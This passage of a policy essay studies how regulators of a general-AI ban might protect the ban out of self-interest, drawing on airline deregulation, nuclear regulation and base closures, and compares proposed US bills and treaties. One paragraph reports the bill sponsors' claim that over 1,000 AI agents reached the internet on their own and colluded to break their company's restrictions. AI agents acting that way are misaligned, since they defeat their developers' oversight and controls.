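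Congress moved more slowly than the Board. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, a Senate committee rewrote its bill through 18 sessions over three months before approving it. The House passed the Airline Deregulation Act by 363 votes to 8 in September 1978, and Carter signed it in October. The Board lost control of domestic routes at the end of 1981 and of domestic fares a year later. (Bailey puts two years between these dates, but the Act provided for one.) The Board closed on 1 January 1985.

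Later evidence suggests that the advice to deregulate was right. Average fares per mile have roughly halved since 1977 after inflation, though that overstates the effect of deregulation because better aircraft would have lowered costs anyway. Bailey cites a more careful comparison by the economists Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose, who estimated what fares would have been in 2005 under the Board's old formula. Actual fares were about 30 percent lower, which saved passengers some $28 billion that year.

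### Why the Board's advice changed

Political scientists in the 1970s usually held that agencies, the industries they regulated and friendly members of Congress protected one another. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) attributed much of this arrangement's rapid collapse to ideas. Politicians faced with a sudden problem, such as the inflation of the 1970s, have no time to invent a policy, so they adopt one that experts have already worked out. By 1975 economists had been preparing the case against the Board for 25 years.

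But ideas alone cannot explain the timing. Levine published his California comparison in 1965, yet the Board became stricter in the early 1970s, when its officials could have read the same research that later persuaded Pulsifer. By 1976, though, Kennedy had made the subject prominent and the White House had chosen a chairman open to reform.

McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* starts from the objection that a theory that explains regulation by the power of interest groups should also be able to explain deregulation. Some evidence supports such a theory. United, then the largest airline, came out for deregulation in 1975, after the Board had given it almost no new routes for eight years. McDonnell also notes that the pilots' union, which had much to lose, employed no full-time lobbyists, perhaps because it expected the airlines to do the lobbying. But most airlines and their unions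 still opposed reform in 1976, so the Board was not simply arguing for what the industry wanted.

The Board's partial reforms may also have created demand for full deregulation. By 1978 an airline could face new competitors on its best routes while still needing permission to enter theirs or to abandon a route that lost money. The law still provided for protected routes, so a court might have overturned Kahn's reforms, or a later chairman might have reversed them. An airline could reasonably prefer complete deregulation to more years of uncertainty. This helps explain why opposition had nearly vanished by the time Congress voted, but it can't explain the Board's request of April 1976, which came before most of the disorder.

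Presidential appointments fit the timing best, because each change of direction followed a change of chairman. Timm's Board protected the airlines, Robson's asked for reform and Kahn's began it, while the law stayed the same and most of the staff presumably did too. Appointments don't explain why two presidents from different parties wanted reform, and Derthick and Quirk's emphasis on ideas is more convincing on that question.

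The chairmen also had little reason to care whether the Board survived. Robson later recalled that he had few views on airline regulation when he sought a post in Ford's administration. He reasoned that no agency would have money for new programmes, but that airline deregulation was already under discussion. "You don't get a chance to change things very significantly very often," he said. His ambition was as personal as that of any official who wants to expand an agency, but he could satisfy it by shrinking the Board.

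Kahn had a professorship to return to, and he left the Board after about 16 months to become Carter's adviser on inflation. Levine and Bakes went on to run airlines. Gaskins became chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was then deregulating trucking. These careers show that dismantling an agency could help its leaders professionally, though they do not prove that anyone at the Board was seeking such jobs. A career official who had spent 20 years learning the Board's route cases had no similar prospects.

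### Where the staff and the work went

Civil service rules limited what ordinary staff stood to lose. Federal employees can generally follow their work when it moves to another department, and those who lose their posts get some preference when applying for others. The Act also gave more than six years' notice of the closure, which was enough time for many to retire or find another job. Some employees probably disagreed with Kahn and went along because he was in charge. He filled many of the top posts from outside, which suggests that he did not expect the existing managers to carry out his programme.

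Several of the Board's functions survived it, as the table shows.

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Domestic routes | Control ended in 1981 |
| Domestic fares | Control ended a year later |
| Airline mergers | Transportation Department in 1985, Justice Department in 1989 |
| International routes | Transportation Department |
| Subsidies for small-town service | Transportation Department |
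| Safety rules | With the aviation safety agency since 1958 |

The last row matters for any comparison with AI because, by the 1970s, the Board no longer wrote safety rules or investigated crashes. A chairman who was wrong about deregulation might have caused bankruptcies and higher fares, but nobody could have blamed the Board for approving an unsafe plane. Officials deciding whether to relax a ban on general AI would have to consider deaths as well as prices.

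### A ten-year subsidy in its fifth decade

Small towns feared losing air service once the Board could no longer require airlines to provide it. To win their support, Congress put a subsidy called Essential Air Service into the 1978 Act, initially for ten years. It extended the programme in 1987 and removed the expiry date in 1996.

The programme cost about $633.5 million a year as of May 2026 and served nearly 180 communities, 65 of them in Alaska, according to CBS News' *Trump budget proposal could threaten airline service at downstate Illinois airports*. That is roughly $3.5 million per community. The government pays airlines the difference between a route's costs and its ticket revenue, plus a 5 percent profit.

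Vermont Public's *Rutland officials concerned over renewed threats to regional airline subsidies* (2026) describes one of the routes. Cape Air flies nine-seat planes between Rutland, Vermont, and Boston three times a day each way, with fares from $79. It carried just under 10,000 passengers in 2025, an average of between four and five per flight. The White House calls the programme "out of control" and says it pays for half-empty planes, which is about right for Rutland. The town's mayor replies that the flights bring in skiers and business. Vermont's only other commercial airport is roughly 70 miles away.

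The administration asked Congress to cut $372 million from the programme for fiscal year 2027. Congress had rejected its previous attempt and approved $514 million. In June 2026 a House committee rejected the new cut too, according to *House Committee Approves FY27 DOT/FAA Spending Bill With $4 Billion for AIP*, a bulletin from AAAE, an association of airport managers. The committee voted for $538.3 million, and fees from aircraft crossing American airspace would bring the total to almost $713 million. The final amount was still undecided in late November. Congress had frozen federal spending at the previous year's levels until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026).

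The Board closed more than 40 years ago, so it cannot be responsible for the subsidy's long life. Towns, small airlines and their senators have defended the subsidy, including Susan Collins of Maine, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee and called it "truly a lifeline". A legislature that relaxed a ban on general AI might have to make similar promises, perhaps to regions with inspection centres or to companies built around the ban. Those promises could easily outlast both the ban and the agency that enforced it.

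### What a sponsor could learn from the Board's advice

A sponsor that thinks an agency is defending a ban out of self-interest can replace the agency's leaders. Ford and Carter did this without first abolishing the Board or dismissing its staff, and the Board's advice changed within about a year. Kahn's Board also relaxed many of its rules while the old law was still in force, so Congress could see some of the results before it voted on deregulation. The new leaders of an AI agency could do the same if the law gave them enough discretion, for example to approve a few training runs that their predecessors would have refused.

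Advice against an agency's own interest usually carries extra weight, but Kahn's support for the 1978 Act told Carter rather little, because Carter had appointed him to deregulate. Pulsifer's report was more informative, because he and his colleagues were career officials whose own office would lose its work, although the Board must have known his views when it asked him. Kahn's support might also have been more informative than it looks if he really was undecided when he arrived.

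The best evidence came from outside the Board, because anyone could compare its regulated fares with the unregulated fares for flights within California. A worldwide ban on general AI would leave no unregulated state for comparison, so a sponsor would depend much more on the agency's advice. The sponsor would also find it harder to tell whether a new leader had corrected the agency's bias or replaced it with another.

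Fare competition was also easy to try in stages. The Board could begin with discounts on some seats and open a few airports, then stop if the results were bad. Congress deregulated cargo a year before passenger service and spread the rest over six years. *The Changing Airline Industry* (1981), congressional testimony from July of that year, said it was still too early to call the policy a success or a failure, and Congress could wait for clearer results.

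Whether a sponsor should relax a rule depends heavily on whether it can reverse a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that relaxing a rule gains 10 a year for ten years if it is safe and loses 20 a year if it is not. A sponsor that can reverse a mistake after one year loses 20, so it should relax the rule if it thinks the chance of safety is above 17 percent. If it can never reverse the mistake, it loses 200 over the ten years and needs a chance above 67 percent. If the loss could reach 10,000, as it might in a catastrophe, it needs a chance above 99 percent.

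Some ways of relaxing an AI ban could be reversed, such as letting researchers run a restricted model inside a guarded data centre, but publishing the model's parameters could not, because nobody could recover every copy. Even airline deregulation became hard to undo once airlines had rebuilt their networks around large hubs, which hardly anyone had expected them to do. The economist John Howard Brown writes that the changes in entry and routes "surprised many economists", even though these experts had been right about fares.

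A leader appointed to remove restrictions can also be wrong. In 1981 President Reagan chose Richard Pratt, an economist who favoured deregulation, to head the agency that supervised American savings and loan associations. Rising interest rates had already made many of these lenders insolvent. In 1982 the agency lowered their capital requirements, and many of them kept growing and made riskier loans. Pratt's successor, Edwin Gray, tried to tighten the rules again, but the industry and Congress strongly resisted. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Earlier losses and other laws caused much of that, but the looser rules let insolvent lenders stay open and lose more.

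Pratt and Kahn were both academic economists who loosened the rules of the agencies they ran. A president could not have told from their qualifications or confidence which of them would turn out to be right. Unlike Pratt, Kahn could point to California and Texas, where airlines had already flown for years without the Board's controls.

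## Who could relax the ban under the AI bills and treaties now proposed

A new head of an AI agency could relax a ban, as Alfred Kahn relaxed the airline rules, only if the law or treaty let the agency change its own rules. Otherwise the ban would continue until a legislature or a group of states voted to relax it.

Four drafts are detailed enough to compare: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI, MIRI's agreement of November 2025, and the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency.

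| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | MIRI agreement | Book treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The department's Secretary, yearly | Congress | The technical body, subject to a council veto | The Executive Council, or the Director-General for 30 days |
| Who proposes changes | The Secretary for the threshold, members of Congress for the ban | The Energy Secretary or members of Congress | The technical body | The Director-General for definitions, any member state for amendments |
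| Who pays | Congress | Congress | Governments, through a budget the council controls | Member states, on a scale based on the UN's |
| What happens if nobody acts | The ban and the pause continue | The programme ends after seven years | The treaty continues | The treaty continues |
| Who advises on the danger | The department and its Advisory Board | The Energy Department | The technical body | The Technical Secretariat |

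The table assumes that Congress would fund both American bodies through ordinary appropriations. Under all four drafts, the body that enforces the rules would also be a main source of advice on whether the danger persists.

### A permanent ban and a pause without a date

Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the American ban on superintelligence would have no expiry date, so ending it would take another act of Congress. Repeal would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the President's signature. Forty-one senators could therefore keep the ban in force even if the department wanted to end it.

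The same rules make the bill hard to pass, because a new version in the next Congress would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The department would have much more influence over what the ban covered. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so somebody would have to test each suspect system and decide whether it qualified. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands and carrying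 out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Some existing systems may already qualify. In announcing the bill, its sponsors cited more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had reached the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A strict interpretation of "deceive humans" could cover models already on sale, while a loose one might cover almost none. The department could therefore relax or tighten the law more by changing its interpretation than by moving the compute threshold. Companies could sue, and since 2024 American courts have not deferred to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, but judges would still rely heavily on the department's tests for the facts.

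The threshold of 10²⁵ operations determines which other systems count as advanced and so need approval. The Secretary would adjust it every year, according to The Standard. If the Secretary could raise it, a change to 10²⁶ would exempt every model between the two thresholds from these rules without a vote in Congress. The President appoints the Secretary, so a President who wanted to relax them could choose someone who agreed.

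Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune the advanced systems that the pause covers until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Delays at the department would therefore prolong the pause, and a literal interpretation of "fully staffed" could make it permanent. For example, a department with 1,000 posts that lost 8 percent of its staff each year and took three months to replace each of them would have about 20 vacancies at any time. Congress could avoid this by ending the pause when the department had filled, say, 90 percent of its posts.

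The pause could end only after the department hired people and wrote rules, so officials who wanted a bigger department would have a reason to end it quickly. Officials who wanted the pause to continue for its own sake would have to leave posts empty. Opponents of AI in Congress could also prolong the pause by refusing the department money, while a President who disliked the department might staff it as fast as possible to get the pause lifted.

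In March 2026, Sanders also introduced S. 4214, a bill to halt the construction of new data centres (U.S. Congress, 2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. No agency could prolong or end it, so agency self-interest would not be a concern. But Congress would have no deadline, and nobody would have a duty to tell it when the moratorium was no longer needed.

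The Blaze's *Bern notice*, an opinion article by Justin Haskins, criticises the superintelligence bill for giving one department so much power. Haskins worries that officials could favour companies with political connections, and that an industry that captured this regulator would control the rules for the whole country. He sees an advantage in leaving more to the states, which could try different rules and correct their mistakes. Leaving a ban to the states would not work, because a company could train its model in the least strict one. But his concern about concentrated power is reasonable, since the same department would write the rules, test the systems and order the destruction of those it judged too dangerous.

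### A testing programme that expires

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives its agency less freedom. The bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Secretary can only propose a different definition. The new definition would take effect if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which the President would normally have to sign.

If Congress never did so, the rule would become looser as algorithms improved. At the low estimate in Peter Barnett's paper, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. After seven years, a system as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need about 5 × 10²², roughly 1/2,000 of the threshold. The largest models would probably still be covered, because companies also use more compute each year, but many smaller models that capable would not be.

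The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Energy Department would have to start the programme within 90 days and send Congress a plan recommending a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, so the first plan might be based on about nine months of testing. The plan would cover any need for "a new office within an existing agency, a new agency, or additional funding". The department would update it at least once a year, so Congress could have received about seven versions by the time the programme expired.

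The department would therefore advise Congress on whether to give the department itself a permanent task. The programme would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The Energy Department owns the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it would be an obvious candidate to run a nationalised AI project. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the plan and its inclusion of nationalisation as signs that the senators take superintelligence seriously.

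A request for more money in these plans would be poor evidence of self-interest, because Congress would have asked the department what resources it needed. Congress would get more useful advice if it also required an equally detailed plan for closing the programme, including an estimate of the risks. The GAO could prepare the section on staff and money, since its own budget would not depend on the answer.

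Another problem with the expiry clause is that it ends the programme but not the separate duty to take part in it. Nobody may deploy an advanced system without meeting that duty, and the fine is at least $1 million a day. If the programme lapsed, companies would have no way to meet the duty. A court would probably decide that the duty had lapsed too, but a cautious company might not want to risk the fine. It might instead join the Energy Department in asking Congress to renew the programme. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ended the duty on the same day as the programme.

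### The Director-General's power under the book treaty

*Article III* from If Anyone Builds It would divide the International Superintelligence Agency into three parts. A Conference of all members would adopt the budget, an Executive Council of 15 states would oversee the agency, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work. The Council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but they would have no veto.

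The Director-General could immediately change the compute threshold, the size of the chip clusters the treaty covers and the limits on research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change would last 30 days and then need the Council's approval. In practice, the Director-General could only use this power to tighten the rules, because leaving a strict rule in place for another month is rarely a security risk. The power is sensible while the danger is real, since a new training method might make the old threshold unsafe overnight. But Article III doesn't prevent the Director-General from issuing a slightly different change on the 31st day. The treaty should forbid this unless the Council has voted.

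Ordinary changes would begin with the Secretariat, whose Director-General would propose a new threshold. If the Council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, it would accept or reject the proposal by majority vote. The article gives the Council no right to propose its own threshold. This procedure is close to the take-it-or-leave-it vote in Romer and Rosenthal's model, with the existing rule staying in force if the Council rejects the proposal. A Director-General who wanted to keep the ban could decline to propose a change.

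If the Director-General refused to propose relaxing the ban, the Council's main recourse would be to replace them, which takes a two-thirds vote, or 10 of the 15 members if all of them vote. Nine members could pass a proposal to relax the ban if they received one, but they couldn't remove the Director-General. Six members who supported the ban could block the removal, and they could also block the appointment of a successor who intended to relax it.

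Tightening the rules would be much easier. A quorum is ten members, so if only ten attended, six votes could approve a stricter threshold.

Member states could also amend the treaty. Under *Article XIV* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, any member may propose an amendment, but a third must support considering it and all must accept it. If the Council recommended the amendment, members would have 90 days to object and silence would count as acceptance, but a single objection would still defeat it. With 100 members, each independently 99 percent likely to accept, the chance that all would accept is about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). The real chance might be higher because governments influence one another, but one government that gained from the ban could block the change alone.

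The members would also meet in Geneva every three years to check that the treaty was achieving its purposes, but Article XIV does not require them to consider whether the ban is still needed. Adding that question would take almost no effort, and the Secretariat would then have to prepare an answer even if it preferred not to raise the subject.

Member states would pay for the agency's regular budget on a scale based on the UN's. The United States and China together currently pay about 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. They could pay a similar share for the AI agency but would have only two votes in the Conference, so states that paid very little could vote to keep the agency large.

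The treaty also lets members make voluntary contributions to safety research. Research that could show how to end the ban would therefore have less reliable funding from the agency than the inspections that enforce it. Members could still fund such research themselves, but only within the agency's rules on what researchers may study.

### Leaving the treaty

Article XV of the proposed *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would give the treaty unlimited duration. A state could leave after 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. But in those 12 months it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. The remaining members could later take protective action against it if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

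The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with only three months' notice and does not make it give up its reactors. The stricter terms for AI are reasonable if the danger is real, because a state that could leave with its chips could soon build a banned system. But they would also prevent members from using the threat of leaving to change an outdated rule. The agency's staff would have little reason to fear losing members, even if many governments thought the ban had become pointless.

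If the United States joined such a treaty and also passed the Sanders–Casar bill, repealing the law would not by itself make general AI legal there. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence. A department that wanted to protect the ban could therefore help negotiate a treaty that a later Congress would find hard to escape. It would also have a good reason to want one, since an American ban could not stop other countries from building the same systems.

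### A smaller council in MIRI's agreement

MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 would give the technical body more formal power over definitions but place it under fewer governments. The body would keep a list of approved methods and could change what counts as dangerous. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto the body's decisions and would control its budget.

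With a list of approved methods, a new method would presumably stay illegal until the technical body added it, so a harmless method would remain banned if the body did nothing. This is the right default for a method nobody understands, but researchers who had found a safe approach would depend on the body to examine it promptly. A deadline for the body to answer, perhaps with automatic referral to the Council, would help.

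If either government could veto a change alone, relaxing the ban would take the agreement of both governments and the technical body. If the governments could only veto a change together, the technical body's decision would stand whenever they disagreed with each other.

The United States and China would also be harder to mislead than most members of a 15-state council. Both have AI companies and government scientists who could check the technical body's claims, and each could read the other's public research. A small state elected to the larger council for two years might have nobody who could check those claims. The disadvantage of the smaller council is that its two rival members might keep the ban because neither trusted the other to relax it safely, even if the agency's staff recommended relaxing it.

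### Separating enforcement from advice on the danger

The most direct way to reduce an agency's influence over its own future is to have someone else judge the danger. Congress made a comparable change when it split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

By the early 1970s, the commission's duties to promote and to regulate nuclear power openly conflicted. Milton Shaw directed its reactor development and controlled most of the research on reactor safety, but he cared more about building a new type of reactor than about that research. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the government's own laboratories expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems that the commission had defended. In 1973 the commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned.

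The Energy Reorganization Act gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its own research office. It assigned weapons work and the development of new energy sources to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Safety was one reason for the split, but after the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon also wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources quickly.

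The NRC inherited most of its staff from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The split may also have contributed to the caution that critics later complained of, because no part of the NRC was responsible for the benefits of nuclear power.

The split for AI would instead leave one body to license, inspect and punish, and have another report whether a class of systems was still dangerous. The 1974 case suggests that the second body should have its own laboratory and budget, and hire people from outside the enforcement agency. It should also have to estimate the benefits of the prohibited systems, so that its staff could not ignore the benefits lost to a ban that was no longer needed.

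The second body could develop an interest of its own. If its only task were to study whether general AI was dangerous, it too might close when the danger ended. Giving it permanent work as well, such as testing medical AI or advising several departments on computer security, would reduce that risk.

The Advisory Board in the Sanders–Casar bill would only partly do this job, because it would advise the department rather than Congress. Sanders and Casar describe its advice as "independent", and Sanders promised rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But a Secretary might be able to replace advisers who gave unwelcome advice. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the government's main vaccine committee.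 The board would be more independent if its members had fixed terms, their own staff and a duty to report directly to Congress.

An agency can ignore even an independent adviser. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. But the board can only recommend safety rules. After a fire on an airliner in 1988, it recommended fire detectors for certain cargo holds, and the aviation regulator refused to require them. In 1996 a fire in that kind of hold caused a ValuJet plane to crash in Florida, killing 110 people. If an adviser on AI found that the danger had passed, the enforcement agency could ignore it too, unless the legislature had to respond to the report.

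Separation would also weaken enforcement by splitting up a small group of experts. If a country had 60 people able to test the most advanced models and 20 moved to the advisory body, the agency would lose a third of its testers. Inspectors learn things about the danger that advisers need to know, and advisers may notice a violation that inspectors would miss. Two bodies with different managers and secrecy rules would probably share this information more slowly than two offices in the same building.

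### Letting others force a vote

A legislature can keep its agency without letting it control which changes come to a vote. The book treaty, for instance, could let any three members of the Executive Council propose a new threshold, and let the Council amend the Director-General's proposals. In the United States, the law could require both chambers of Congress to vote whenever an independent body reported that a class of systems was safe.

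Congress already has procedures of this kind. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, 30 senators can force a committee to release a resolution against a new regulation, and opponents cannot block the vote with a filibuster. Congress went further when it wanted to close military bases, which members had long protected to keep jobs in their districts. An independent commission drew up a list of bases to close. If the President accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. This process closed more than a hundred major bases in rounds between 1988 and 2005.

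The base-closing procedure worked because the bases closed if Congress did nothing. Using it for general AI would be dangerous, since a divided Congress could end the ban by failing to act, without agreeing that this was safe. A guaranteed vote that left the ban in force if the motion failed would be safer. It would stop the agency and its allies from keeping the subject off the agenda, though they could still persuade legislators to vote no.

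Frequent votes also increase the chance of ending the ban too early. Suppose the danger persists for ten years, but each vote has a 5 percent chance of ending the ban anyway, perhaps after heavy lobbying by AI companies. The chance that the ban ends by mistake in that time is 40 percent with yearly votes (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 14 percent with votes every three years (1 − 0.95³). However, less frequent votes could leave the ban in place longer after the danger ends. If the danger ended at a random moment, the next vote would be six months away on average with yearly votes and 18 months away with votes every three years.

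Legislators could avoid some of this trade-off by voting only after the independent body had reported a change in the evidence. That would give the body much of the power to propose changes that legislators had taken from the agency. It would be worth doing only if the body's members had less to gain from the ban than the agency's staff did.

### Whether highly paid engineers would resist relaxation

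Engineers at an AI agency might earn more if the ban were relaxed, even if they lost their jobs. In an invented example, the agency pays an engineer $200,000 a year, close to the limit for most career staff in the federal government. Companies making tool AI would pay $350,000 while the ban lasted, and companies making general AI would pay $600,000 once it ended. Over the five years after relaxation, the engineer could earn $3 million in industry, compared with $1 million if the ban and the agency job both continued. An engineer motivated only by money would therefore favour relaxing the ban, perhaps before it was safe.

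But this engineer could already have left for a tool AI company and earned $150,000 more a year. Those who stay have shown that they care about something else, such as public service, job security or preventing a catastrophe. We therefore can't infer much about what they would advise from the higher salary they could earn if the ban were relaxed.

Some people in the industry already support a ban that could cost them money. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill and said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". People like them would be natural recruits for the department. Scholz's wording suggests he might change his mind if the risk fell, but an agency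 could also recruit people who would not change theirs.

Rules against regulatory capture can make engineers more dependent on the agency. To stop officials from favouring future employers, a legislature might bar them from working for AI companies for some years after they leave. If the engineer earned nothing during a two-year bar, their earnings over the five years after relaxation would fall from $3 million to $1.8 million, still more than the agency would pay. With a bar longer than about three years and four months, the engineer would lose money if the ban ended. A shorter bar, or pay during it, would avoid giving engineers a financial reason to defend the ban.

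Most inspectors, chip auditors and managers would be in a different position. An inspector who earned $120,000 a year at the agency but could earn only $90,000 elsewhere would lose $150,000 over five years if the agency closed. The agency's advice could therefore depend partly on which group wrote it.

### Guaranteed jobs and rewards for finishing

A sponsor could compensate the people who would lose if the ban were relaxed, for example by promising two years' pay or a comparable government job to everyone who worked at the agency when it closed. For 2,000 people costing $200,000 a year each, including benefits, two years' pay would come to $800 million. The sponsor would pay this only once and would save the agency's budget every year afterward.

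Employees would have to believe the promise, and they would have more reason to trust a severance contract they could enforce in court than a general commitment to find them new jobs, which a future legislature could cancel. An international agency could set aside money for severance each year, so that staff did not depend on a final contribution from governments that had lost interest. The fund would need to belong to the staff. Otherwise the agency could use it to keep going, as UNMOVIC did with its savings.

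Guarantees protect poor performers as well as good ones, and they could fail to keep the most important people. Once relaxation looked likely, AI companies would begin recruiting the agency's engineers, perhaps years before the last restrictions ended. The agency would then lose its best testers just when it had to decide which systems were safe to release. Paying the full amount only to engineers who stayed until the closing date would give them a reason to wait.

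The Energy Department used rewards of this kind at Rocky Flats, a former factory near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In 1995 the department estimated that cleaning up the site would take more than 60 years and cost over $36 billion. It later hired a contractor whose fee grew if the work finished early and below budget. Many employees also received bonuses, though completing the cleanup would end their jobs. The contractor finished in 2005, more than a year ahead of schedule, and the cleanup cost about $7 billion.

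The original estimate may have been much too high, so the rewards probably didn't produce the whole saving. The government had also agreed to leave some contamination deep in the ground, which reduced the work. But Rocky Flats shows that an approaching closure doesn't have to make people work slowly. It also shows why somebody else has to check the result, since a contractor paid to finish early would gain from calling a dirty site clean. State and federal environmental regulators checked it there. A bonus for closing an AI agency would need a similar check, and a mistake could do much more harm.

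### What a weaker agency would cost

A measure that reduces an agency's stake in the ban may also weaken enforcement. Suppose somebody attempts one dangerous training run a year, the agency stops 90 percent of these attempts, and 2 percent of the runs it misses cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.2 percent a year, or about 2 percent over ten years. If moving testers to a separate body reduced the agency's success rate to 85 percent, the ten-year risk would rise to about 3 percent.

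In return, the sponsor might end the ban a few years sooner once the danger had passed. Whether that justifies an additional 1 percent chance of catastrophe depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much people would gain from general AI. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could kill most of humanity would refuse, while someone who expects a smaller disaster and large medical benefits might accept.

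Some of the measures hardly involve this trade-off. The agency would not lose any inspectors if a legal duty ended on the same day as its programme, if council members could propose a threshold, or if every review had to cover whether the ban is still needed. Severance pay costs money but does not require the agency to give up any experts. The original law or treaty could include all of these measures, before companies or officials come to depend on the ban.

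The separate advisory body is the hardest to time. Dividing the experts would do the most harm in the first years of a ban, when testers would be scarcest and the danger most likely to be real. But an agency that had advised alone for ten years might resist giving up that role, and its staff would by then be the only people with experience of the prohibited systems. A legislature could start with a small body of perhaps five testers, give it a legal right to see the agency's results, and set a date for it to grow as more people trained for the work.
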